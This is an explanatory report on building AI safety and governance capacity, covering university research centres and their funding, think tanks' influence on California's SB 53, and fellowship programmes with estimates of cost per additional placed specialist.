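The Center for Human-Compatible AI also began around one professor, but in a department where its work was easier to recognise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, started it at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million over five years and, in 2021, another $11.4 million over five years. This averages about $1.7 million a year over a decade, without the sudden jump in funding that FHI had.

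Much of the centre's research concerns machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from what people do. Russell and his colleagues showed mathematically that, under certain assumptions, such a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence that it may be doing something wrong. Papers of this kind appear at the main AI conferences, so they also help students and professors advance in computer science. The centre has still lost people to companies, including Anca Dragan, one of its senior researchers, who went to Google DeepMind to lead work on AI safety. Such a move leaves the centre with one fewer supervisor but may do more for safety than another paper would.

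In 2017 Canada's federal government committed C$125 million over five years to a national AI strategy and asked CIFAR, a research organisation, to run it. The strategy supports a network of three non-profit institutes with close ties to universities: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR planned to spend C$86.5 million, more than two-thirds of the original budget, on research chairs. Most chair-holders are professors who also belong to one of the institutes. The chairs give them money and time for research, and their universities continue to employ them.

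In its 2021 budget the government promised up to C$443.8 million more over ten years. Much of this was for helping businesses use AI, so the institutes' own funding grew by less than this total. The consultancy Accenture assessed the strategy in 2020, but it did so for CIFAR, which runs the strategy, so its assessment is weaker evidence than an independent government evaluation. Counts of chairs, students and start-ups also don't measure how many researchers would have stayed in Canada anyway. An evaluator could estimate this by comparing where chair-holders and researchers who narrowly missed a chair worked five years later.

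The network became useful for a new purpose in November 2024, when Canada launched its own AI Safety Institute and ran part of the research through CIFAR instead of building a new system for funding academics.

### BOLD and SOFAIR

Britain's newest university laboratories are much more closely tied to government. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, had planned to fund one laboratory with up to £40 million, but in June 2026 it chose two, which will share up to £60 million over six years. Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* puts the share of BOLD, one of the two, at £30 million, so each laboratory can expect at most three-quarters of the £40 million planned for a single one.

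The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) announced that Oxford would host BOLD, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, which will study new ways for AI to learn. Jakob Foerster leads it, with partners at University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London. David Barber of UCL leads SOFAIR, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. It will design open-source AI that can run on widely available hardware. UKRI wants both labs to strengthen British AI and create companies, and neither is mainly a safety laboratory, so a government that also needs independent critics of AI developers must fund them separately.

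The money comes in two stages. Each laboratory initially gets about £8 million, and the remaining funding of up to £44 million, or 73% of the total, depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. According to UKRI's original call for bids, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, the first research grant lasts 18 months and a five-year grant can follow from May 2027. But UKRI (2026) planned to award the full six-year training grant at the start, so doctoral students should still have support if the research grant ends early.

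This is a sensible way to limit losses from a bad choice, although the assessment comes very early. The government announced the winners on 23 June, which left them only a few months to hire people and start work before the autumn assessment. The assessors could judge plans and recruitment but hardly any research. UKRI aimed to give its decision by the start of February 2027. On the original timetable, a laboratory that failed would then have about nine months of research money left, enough time for staff to look for other jobs.

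### Choices to settle before opening

The choice of host department matters most because it affects every other choice. A department will defend a centre more readily if it values what the centre produces. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline wasn't philosophy, a serious handicap for a centre that studies AI. Founders should ask a possible host whom it has promoted recently, and for what work. They should also agree in writing who can freeze hiring, for what reasons and for how long. The agreement could set a size, perhaps 20 staff, at which the centre and the university review whether the centre should move to a larger department or become independent.

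A director needs enough academic standing to attract researchers and argue with a dean, but a distinguished researcher may be a poor manager. UKRI asks for an academic director who has run large groups, as well as a laboratory manager and people responsible for finance and training. A smaller centre can split the job between a research director and an executive director. The executive director should have the authority to make commitments to the university, since FHI had devoted administrators and still fell out with its faculty.

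Core funding, which a centre can spend on its own priorities, would have spared FHI some of its early detours. Founders also need to know who will pay for buildings and administration. UKRI covers 80% of the full cost of the first research grants, so a laboratory whose work costs £7.5 million receives £6 million, and the university or its partners must find the other £1.5 million. If the remaining £22 million for each laboratory came at the same rate, they would have to find another £5.5 million. A host that hasn't budgeted for this may see a successful centre as a drain on its finances.

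Sandberg argues that long and flexible funding is worth more than a large sum, and the length of doctoral training supports this. A studentship at BOLD or SOFAIR lasts four years, so a three-year grant couldn't fund even one student to completion. A six-year grant could fund two intakes a year apart, with a year to spare. Donors who dislike long commitments could promise five years and decide on renewal at the end of the third, which would give staff two years' notice.

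Compute limits what a centre can study. UKRI's original plan guaranteed one laboratory 2 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, through a shared national scheme. That equals about 228 chips running all year, enough for many experiments on small and open models but far too few to train a frontier model. The government can also give national emergencies priority, although it promises notice and help with rescheduling. A centre with a conference deadline or a visiting team should keep some money to rent chips elsewhere.

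The right to hire deserves as much attention as the grant. Early in the Covid pandemic, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran a forecasting project and found a donor to expand it. The expansion never happened because the university found the money too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. A centre should get permission in advance to employ engineers and contractors as well as academics, with a deadline for the university to approve each appointment.

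Dismissing staff at Oxford was practically impossible, so FHI took chances on unusual people by offering them contracts of two or three years. It offered extensions to only about 30%. Short contracts let a director correct hiring mistakes, but they also put off good candidates who have families or need visas. Visas matter a great deal in this field because foreign students earned 55% of American doctorates in subjects related to AI software in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). UKRI allows international students to fill at most half of the places it funds at each laboratory, so a centre that wants more must fund the rest from other sources.

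Universities rarely match company pay but may be able to narrow the gap. UKRI suggests that outside partners could supplement academic salaries, which would help with recruitment but could make staff reluctant to criticise those partners. If a university's pay scale has no suitable grade for a senior engineer, founders should ask for one before they advertise the job.

Staff at FHI did not have to teach. This gave them more time for research, but fewer chances to meet the faculty's students or help its professors. A light load of perhaps one course a year seems better, because it lets a centre find promising students early. Supervision also takes time. UKRI requires at least the equivalent of six full-time research staff to support ten doctoral students, and it won't pay for supervisors' time. The host has to free supervisors from other duties or expect them to supervise outside working hours.

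### Whether universities can keep researchers

The usual worry is that companies will hire everyone a centre trains. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (Science, 2023) found that about 70% of new North American AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

The trend in first jobs has since changed direction. The table uses Stanford HAI's figures for new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into one of three sectors.

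| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Stanford HAI also gives industry's share in 2024 as 62.75%. That figure includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other kinds of work, while the 65% leaves them out. The 77% and 65% figures are calculated on the same basis, so they can be compared directly.

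Companies hired eight more of these graduates in 2024 than in 2022, while universities hired 66 more. Stanford HAI concludes that the figures challenge the idea of an academic brain drain. They are encouraging, but they cover only two years and count only first jobs. A graduate who takes a short research post and later joins a company is counted as academic, and professors who leave aren't counted. Some graduates may also have chosen universities because companies were offering fewer junior jobs.

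Universities, however, produce few leading models. Of the 95 models that Stanford HAI counts as notable in 2025, industry produced 87, academia produced one, and five were collaborations between the two. The research group Epoch AI selects these models partly for performance and partly for influence, so the list is not a census, but the gap is too large for the selection to explain. The gap reflects resources as well as talent. The world's AI chips have the combined computing power of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, and almost no university can afford more than a tiny fraction of that capacity.

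A new centre should not plan to compete with companies at building frontier models. BOLD and SOFAIR seem to follow this approach, since UKRI told applicants to avoid areas that commercial laboratories already emphasise. Foerster says Britain can't win simply by outspending the largest companies, and proposes finding more efficient ways to build AI instead. A few hundred chips may be enough to show that a new method deserves a larger trial.

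### What universities do best

Training is the strongest reason to fund a university centre, even if most of its students leave. When a company trains a researcher, it usually keeps to itself what that person learns, at least for a while. A university's graduates spread across companies, government institutes and other universities, as graduates of Berkeley's centre have. If half of a centre's 20 doctoral students join AI developers and two join a government institute, the public still benefits, provided the students learned something they wouldn't have learned elsewhere.

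Universities can also work on a problem before anyone will pay for a solution. FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when few companies had any reason to do so. Some of its other subjects, such as the limits of interstellar civilisation, have had no comparable practical use so far. A funder who wants early work on neglected risks has to accept that some of it will not prove useful.

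Academics should also be freer than a company's staff to criticise its products. Outside criticism is especially valuable when developers disclose little, and the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 didn't release their training code. But this freedom depends on job security. A researcher on a two-year contract may worry that publishing an unwelcome finding will put renewal at risk, so a centre that expects to criticise powerful companies needs at least a few permanent posts.

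The most practical objection to universities is that they hire slowly, and FHI shows how much harm this can do. But hiring rules protect applicants from favouritism, so a host university is unlikely to abandon them altogether. It could let the centre make fixed-term appointments within an agreed budget and check a sample afterwards. If the host refuses, the founders can set up a non-profit beside the university, as the governance team did in 2021. The non-profit would hire faster, but it could not award degrees and might find it harder to get public research grants.

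Incentives to publish are harder to change. A young academic usually gains more from a new result than from repeating somebody else's test, maintaining software or writing a confidential note for a ministry. FHI's early staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and Sandberg says this pressure affected whom they could hire. A centre can employ engineers and policy staff whose careers don't depend on publication, and count tools and replications when it decides on renewals. Its doctoral students will still need papers to get academic jobs elsewhere, so it shouldn't give them most of the maintenance work.

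Lack of access to frontier models is the most serious limit on research that needs the newest systems. Academics can develop tests on open models and have a government institute run them on closed ones. This works better if a few people hold posts at both institutions, since they can explain why a test fails without sending secret results back to the university. But the academics still couldn't examine an unreleased model themselves.

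## Running a think tank that governments use

A think tank can reward work that universities tend to undervalue, such as a two-page note for a minister who has to decide within days. It can't make anyone follow its advice, and it usually has no special access to AI models, so its leaders have to plan how a finding will reach officials as carefully as they plan the research.

### Five routes into government

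A commissioned study has an advantage because someone in government has asked for the answer. An organisation that wants to win one needs experts whom both sides of a dispute will accept, and enough of them to finish before the issue is decided. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked three experts to help develop a better approach, as the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced. Their group published a draft in under six months and the final report in under nine. Newsom signed a law that drew on the report on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the announcement. This was quick for legislation, partly because a legislator was already preparing a new bill.

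A private briefing can work within days, as AISI's November letter to Burnham did, but AISI's staff already worked for his government. An outside group may need years of being brief, discreet and usually right before a government listens to it as readily. By briefing privately, it also gives up public credit, so it may have little to show its funders.

To testify to a legislature, a think tank needs an expert who can answer hostile questions in public and a colleague who follows the committee's calendar. Preparing testimony takes a few weeks, and legislators may not use it until months later. The opening findings of California's new law, SB 53, mention testimony from hearings alongside the experts' report, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

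Draft text saves a busy legislator the work of turning a principle into a clause. To provide it, a think tank needs lawyers, a legislator willing to carry the bill and a draft that is ready before the deadline for amendments. In California, outside groups often "sponsor" bills, meaning they help develop and promote them. SB 53 had three sponsors. On 9 July, 22 days after the experts' final report, one of the sponsors, Encode AI (2025), welcomed amendments based on the report's recommendations. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so a think tank may have to leave this work to a separate advocacy group.

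The slowest route to influence is for staff to take government jobs. Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019 and joined the White House in 2021. Saif Khan, who had studied the computer chip supply chain at CSET, joined the National Security Council staff. A think tank that wants this kind of influence must hire people whom governments would want and accept losing them. Fellowships in government offices are a temporary version of this route. Staff who move into government can explain a finding many times and adapt it as circumstances change, but they now work for the government and may have to drop their former employer's favourite proposal.

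### Four types of think tank

Funding and staff largely determine which of these routes a think tank can use.

| Type and example | Main funding | Staff | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-based: CSET | Charitable grants | Policy researchers, data analysts and translators | American national security officials and Congress |
| Long-established contractor: RAND | Government contracts | Well over a thousand people from many disciplines | The agencies that commission its work |
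| Specialist AI governance group: GovAI | Charitable grants | A small research team and visiting fellows | Officials, AI developers and other researchers |
| Public-interest critic: Ada Lovelace Institute | A charitable foundation | Social researchers, lawyers and policy staff | Parliament, regulators and the British public |

CSET can choose its own subjects and publish most of what it finds. Its data analysts and translators let it answer questions that a lone policy writer couldn't, such as what can be learned about China's AI plans from Chinese-language documents. It also maintains public tools, including AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. This model suits a funder who wants officials to have a shared set of facts, though a university's hiring rules may slow it down.

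RAND began in the 1940s as a research project for the American air forces and became an independent non-profit in 1948. Its long contracts to run research centres for the military give it secure offices, staff with security clearances and an audience of officials who expect its reports. A new group would need decades to build these. The drawback is that clients choose many of the research questions and some of the findings stay secret.

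GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left Oxford in 2021, is far smaller and works mainly on frontier AI. In 2023 its researchers joined employees of several AI developers in proposing safety standards and reporting duties for frontier models. Co-authors from industry can correct technical mistakes and make a proposal more practical, but their involvement is also a good reason to check whether the proposal is too easy on their employers.

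The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with £5 million over five years. The institute often studies the people AI affects, and it has brought members of the public together to deliberate on technologies such as facial recognition. The AI Now Institute, which began at New York University in 2017, is a more combative critic of the power of large technology companies. Such critics may get fewer private briefings, but they can still advise governments. In 2021 the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, hired AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker and two of her colleagues as advisers.

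A government that already has a technical institute probably gains most from a think tank that criticises its policies, since the institute's own staff can't easily do so. A government without such an institute may first need a think tank it can hire to answer its ministers' questions.

### From the California report to SB 53

In California, 165 companies and organisations opposed state senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to lead a new expert group. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which made it hard to dismiss the group as supporters of the bill.

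The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which lists 23 authors. It sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", supports them with cases from the history of the internet, tobacco and energy, and takes no position on any bill. Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Helen Toner of CSET were among the 24 named reviewers of the draft, and more than 60 people and organisations sent comments after its publication.

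*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. The table compares those recommendations with the law that Newsom signed.

| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 requires | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, but may redact trade secrets | Close |
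| Disclose tests done before release and outsiders' part in them | Large developers summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Close |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, and the public may report them too | Close, but few incidents count |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps even when a danger breaks no law | Developers may not punish safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers, whether or not these break a law | Partial, because it covers only staff with safety duties |
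| Choose thresholds that fit the law's purpose and can change | Compute and revenue decide who must comply, and a state department advises yearly on changes | Partial |
| Expand outside evaluation and protect the researchers who do it | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors | Weak |

The row on thresholds shows the clearest departure from the report and some of the best evidence of its influence. Bommasani and colleagues advised against relying on training compute alone, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model, and they also disliked general measures of a company's size. SB 53 uses both measures. It defines a frontier model by compute alone, at more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

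But the state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how easy this is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it. The experts' report had listed the same three considerations. This specific match is much harder to explain by chance than the general resemblance between the report and the law, since many groups wanted more transparency in 2025.

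Some of SB 53 clearly came from elsewhere. The version that a Senate committee considered on 25 March 2025, nearly three months before the final report, already had whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers and start-ups. That plan had also appeared in SB 1047. The July amendments expanded the bill to cover transparency. An analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explicitly links a new requirement for third-party assessments to the experts' recommendations.

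Wiener might have restored much of this without their help. MultiState was surprised by how closely the draft report's principles echoed the vetoed bill. Passing a bill had also become politically easier. SB 53 no longer contained SB 1047's most controversial provision, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Anthropic became the first major developer to endorse the new bill, as KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports. The leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a duty to publish one added fairly little to what they had to do.

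New York's legislators passed a similar bill on safety plans and incident reports without support from a governor's expert group, so such a group isn't necessary for a law of this kind. In California, the report probably had less effect on the bill's main ideas than on Newsom's willingness to sign it. He could hardly reject a modest version of principles he had commissioned, especially after vetoing the previous bill.

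### The audits that disappeared

The experts called third-party evaluations key to transparency, arguing that outside evaluators are more numerous, varied and independent than a developer's own testers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The legislature removed this requirement before the final vote, and the September analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

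One of the law's opening findings repeats the experts' sentence about the key instruments of transparency almost word for word, including whistleblower protections and public information, but it also leaves out third-party evaluations. SB 53 also lacks the legal protection that the experts discussed for outside researchers, whom developers can ban for testing their models. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in March 2024.

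Dropping the advice on compulsory audits looks like a mistake. Several people who commented on the draft report made the reasonable point that AI evaluation still lacked agreed standards, and an audit against a poor standard can give false comfort. But a start date of 2030 would have left more than four years to improve the standards, and California's 2026 laws on auditors didn't fill the gap.

Bargaining also weakened the incident reports. In July the bill covered thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that could create a safety risk. After an amendment on 5 September, a theft counted only if it caused injury or death, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. This change partly followed the experts' advice to start with a narrow set of harms. But they also wanted governments to learn about unexpected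 dangers, and a stolen model is dangerous well before it hurts anyone.

The final bargaining happened more than two months after the report came out. A think tank that finishes a commissioned study should therefore keep at least one author and a lawyer available until the vote. They could decide in advance which recommendations matter most and prepare weaker versions that would still be worth having. One fallback for audits might have been to require them only after the state had approved a standard.

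### Why influence is hard to prove

Several groups can honestly claim some credit for SB 53. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* credits the expert group's recommendations. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the law as the end of a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the bill's three sponsors. The expert group's leaders were more modest, saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

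If a law needed four groups to pass, each group can truthfully say that the law would have failed without it. Funders who add up these claims will count four laws instead of one. They can better estimate a group's effect by comparing the law's chances of passing with and without that group. Suppose a $500,000 study raised a bill's chance of passing from 50% to 70%. The study's expected effect is a fifth of a law, at a cost of $2.5 million per law. These figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but a funder who makes even a guess will avoid crediting the study with the whole law.

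Officials rarely settle the question of who influenced a bill. Wiener's spokesman said the late changes came out of talks with the governor's office, companies, advocates, safety experts and academics. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested particular edits, his staff replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions". Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details. Legislators also have a reason to name respected professors as their inspiration and to keep quiet about lobbyists.

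Staff moves are just as hard to interpret. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, after Khan had left CSET to join the government. His research may well have helped, but the government had other experts and its own reasons to act.

The best evidence that a think tank influenced policy is a dated change in an official text that uses the group's distinctive idea or wording, as in SB 53's yearly review of its thresholds. An opponent's admission is also strong evidence, as is an explanation that officials wrote at the time, particularly if they had nothing to gain from giving credit. A comparison with a similar place that lacked the advice can show what might have happened anyway. Press releases, download counts and lists of meetings are much weaker evidence because they show activity or attention but seldom a changed decision.

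A think tank can prepare for this problem before it starts work. It should write down which clause or decision it hopes to change, how likely the change already seems and who else is asking for it. It should then save each public draft and record both the advice that officials took and the advice they rejected. A year later, an outsider could interview the officials and promise not to name them. This might take someone a few weeks, and the staff may learn more from the rejected advice than from the successes.

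### How think tanks go wrong

Think tanks in this field often rely on one funder because few foundations pay for work on AI policy. CSET opened with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. The grant's size and length let it hire a full team quickly, but the foundation could have undone most of that work by changing its mind. Critics can also use such a grant to dismiss a think tank's findings, even if the donor never interferes. Funders can also fail. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund might be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

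Advocacy presented as research does more lasting damage. In 1954 American cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and promised to study smoking and health objectively. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used the committee's successor and other bodies to sustain false doubt about the dangers of smoking. Bommasani and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a warning about companies that control the evidence on their own products, but say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives.

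Groups that want stricter rules can fall into the same habit. A think tank may campaign openly, but its researchers should design studies whose results could contradict the campaign's claims. RAND researchers did this in a study published in January 2024. They compared teams that planned a biological attack with and without help from an AI chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The result applies only to the much weaker models of 2023. But without the comparison group, readers might have blamed the chatbot for plans that people could have made using the internet alone.

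The most common way for a think tank to fail is to run out of money and close. A legislative analysis from spring 2025 lists the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for AI safety laws, as a supporter of SB 53. The group closed later that year after failing to raise enough money. A small group that closes can lose its contacts and its knowledge of a bill within weeks, even if its reports stay online.

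A reserve makes this less likely. For a think tank with 15 staff who cost £100,000 each, six months' pay comes to £750,000. Six months would cover most of the time between the California experts' draft and Newsom's signature. Grants should also end in different years, so that a single refusal doesn't threaten every job. If the organisation still has to close, it should pass its drafts, data and contacts to another group before the staff who can explain them leave.

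## Training people and placing them in public service

Think tanks, university centres and government institutes all hire from the same small group of specialists. A funder can enlarge that group by paying to train people, and can help some of them into government, where pay is lower and hiring is slow. Most programmes measure their success by how many alumni found relevant jobs. This is weak evidence of a programme's value, because some alumni would have found such jobs anyway.

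### From interest to a job

| Stage | Usual length | Who runs it | Where people drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | A few weeks to three months, part-time | Charities, universities, think tanks | Many finish but can't get a mentor |
| Mentored research | About three months | MATS, GovAI | Over 90% of applications fail |
| Doctorate | Four years or more | Universities, often with public money | Companies hire most graduates |
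| Fellowship in government | Ten months to two years | Horizon, TechCongress | Many fellows leave when the placement ends |
| Permanent post | Open-ended | Ministries, legislatures, institutes | Hiring takes months, and companies pay more |

Few people go through every stage. People who want to work on policy often skip the doctorate, and an experienced engineer may go straight to a government post.

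Competition is strongest for mentored research. GovAI received 18,000 applications in a year when it took 81 fellows, or about one place for every 222 applications, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). MATS, which trains technical researchers, made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants in 2026, a rate of 5.5%. The field loses fewer people than these figures suggest, because rejected applicants can try again. About 26% of the MATS applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

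Adding places is hard because fellows need mentors. MATS had 100 mentors for its 120 fellows in summer 2026, and some came from AISI and Anthropic, where their time is already scarce. More research places also won't supply every kind of worker the field needs. GovAI reports growing demand for people who can run programmes, manage operations or handle communications, and it planned a separate track for them in 2026.

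### How the main programmes work

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) ran for 12 weeks in summer 2026. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, so 120 fellows cost about $3.2 million before housing, meals, travel and staff. MATS also offers some fellows an extension of six months or more to continue their research.

MATS (2026) found that its own selection process was poor at predicting who would do well. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. Everything in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Applications still helped screen out weak candidates, but many of the finalists whom MATS rejected would probably have done about as well as those it accepted.

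GovAI's fellows spend three months on a supervised project and attend seminars on AI policy. In 2025 two cohorts worked in London and one in Washington. The annual report gives the number of fellows as 81 in its main text but 74 in the director's introduction. GovAI also supported 15 researchers in one-year posts, and seconded some staff to the British government and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Another 16 people completed its 12-week part-time policy course. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, but this included all its research, so the cost per fellow was much lower than the total divided by the number of fellows.

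The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, places specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Critics object to donors paying for staff in Congress. Horizon also has a part-time remote programme for people who want to move into AI policy. Horizon's job advert *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* mentions 45 participants in the second cohort and grants of up to $100,000 each.

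TechCongress places technologists in Congress only. Its early-career fellows served from January to October 2026 and received $6,125 a month, while senior fellows received $96,720 a year, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. The early-career cohort had 15 members. Reviewers score applications without seeing names and look for both qualifications and an ability to explain technology. Interviews of 20 and 45 minutes follow, according to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*.

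Britain relies more on doctorates. In 2023 UKRI committed £117 million to 12 centres for doctoral training in AI, which teach students in groups instead of leaving each to a single supervisor. A student who started a four-year course in October 2026 will finish in 2030, so these centres can't relieve a shortage of testers this year.

A government can also train the staff it already has. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* describes a fellowship in which academics at Imperial College London helped 20 civil servants with AI projects from their own work. The *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy is a six-week course for congressional staff. These staff already know how a ministry or committee makes decisions, and they have jobs to return to. Six weeks is too short to teach them to test a frontier model, but it may be enough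 to help them question people who have tested one.

### What alumni do next

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 46% of them (72 people) responded. Of these, 78% were doing research on AI alignment or control, including 29% who were working independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who did not respond were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

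A later MATS survey, in 2025, drew 123 answers, but MATS gave no response rate. MATS reports that at least 83% of respondents in every recent cohort worked at AI safety organisations and at least half worked at frontier developers, so the categories must overlap. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Respondents named better research skills as a benefit of the programme 32 times, and a stronger CV, professional contacts or a mentor's reference 75 times in total. This gives some reason to doubt the programme's effect, because a credential can change who gets a job without adding anyone to the field.

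GovAI says about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. It collected the data itself and gives no response rate. Some of the other 40% are in graduate education and may return.

TechCongress and Horizon publish their own counts instead of survey results. TechCongress had placed 123 fellows, of whom 30 (24%) became full-time congressional staff. That share understates how many stayed in public service, because others took public-sector jobs elsewhere. According to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon reported in its 2025 review that its programmes had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years. That total doesn't show how many were still working in the field a year later.

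### The American hiring drive

In October 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to hire more AI specialists. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) describes the White House group that led the effort. By October 2024 the government had hired 250 specialists, according to Lawfare, and it planned to add more than 500 by September 2025.

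Donald Trump returned to office before most of those planned hires could start. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) explains that many of the new specialists were still on probation when mass dismissals began in February 2025, so agencies could remove them easily. The administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary staff at NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 AI experts, told TIME in April 2025 that she thought about 10% of them (roughly 25 people) were still in government.

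Experienced technologists left too. The administration closed 18F, a unit that built digital services for other agencies. By March 2026 more than 387,000 federal employees had left and about 123,000 had joined, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the agency that defends American infrastructure against cyberattacks had lost nearly 40% of its staff in a year. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* reports that the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT jobs by May.

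In December 2025 the same administration launched Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly young, for two years each. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, vets applicants and sends lists of them to other agencies. The pool had reached just over 700 by April 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. But hiring remained slow, and by May agencies had hired about 200 people, of whom only about ten had started work.

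As the scheme neared its first anniversary, about 500 people had started, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. An Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding. Another official posted online that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency then temporarily put him on leave. Most of the first candidates were software engineers and data scientists, so even a full cohort wouldn't necessarily give CAISI the specialists it needs.

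OPM has also set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least 33% of external hires across the government (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Another scheme for young technologists, the U.S. Digital Corps, had its largest graduating class in July (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). These efforts may rebuild some capacity, but after 2025, candidates have good reason to ask how secure the jobs are.

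### The cost of one additional person

Fellowship programmes choose ambitious people who already want to work in the field, so many of them would have entered it without a fellowship.

The best available evidence comes from Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*. They studied four American public-service fellowships, none of them specifically about AI, and compared how employment changed after the fellowship for fellows and for finalists who did not take part. The sample had 2,141 people. They took career histories from public professional profiles, so they did not have to rely on alumni to answer a survey.

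Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap narrowed but lasted for at least eight years. However, 57% of the finalists worked in government at some point, so a programme that took credit for every graduate in public service would greatly exaggerate its effect. Because the programmes didn't choose fellows at random, some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

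A funder can put the counterfactual into a simple formula:

**Cost per additional person = programme cost ÷ [participants × (placement rate with the programme − placement rate without it)]**

TechCongress publishes enough data to try this calculation. Ten months at $6,125 a month comes to $61,250 per early-career fellow, or $918,750 for a cohort of 15. The placement rate is 24%, the share of past fellows who became full-time congressional staff. Nobody has published the share who would have done so without the programme, so the table uses two guesses.

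| Assumed placement rate without TechCongress | Additional congressional staff per cohort | Stipend cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | $316,000 |
| 15% | 1.4 | $652,000 |

A difference of ten percentage points in the guess doubles the cost. Both results leave out recruitment, training and TechCongress's own staff, so the true costs are higher. They also exclude the value of the fellows' ten months of work in Congress, which may be the main benefit. If the funder counted any government job as the outcome, and TechCongress had the 30-point effect that Linos and colleagues found elsewhere, the stipend cost would fall to about $204,000.

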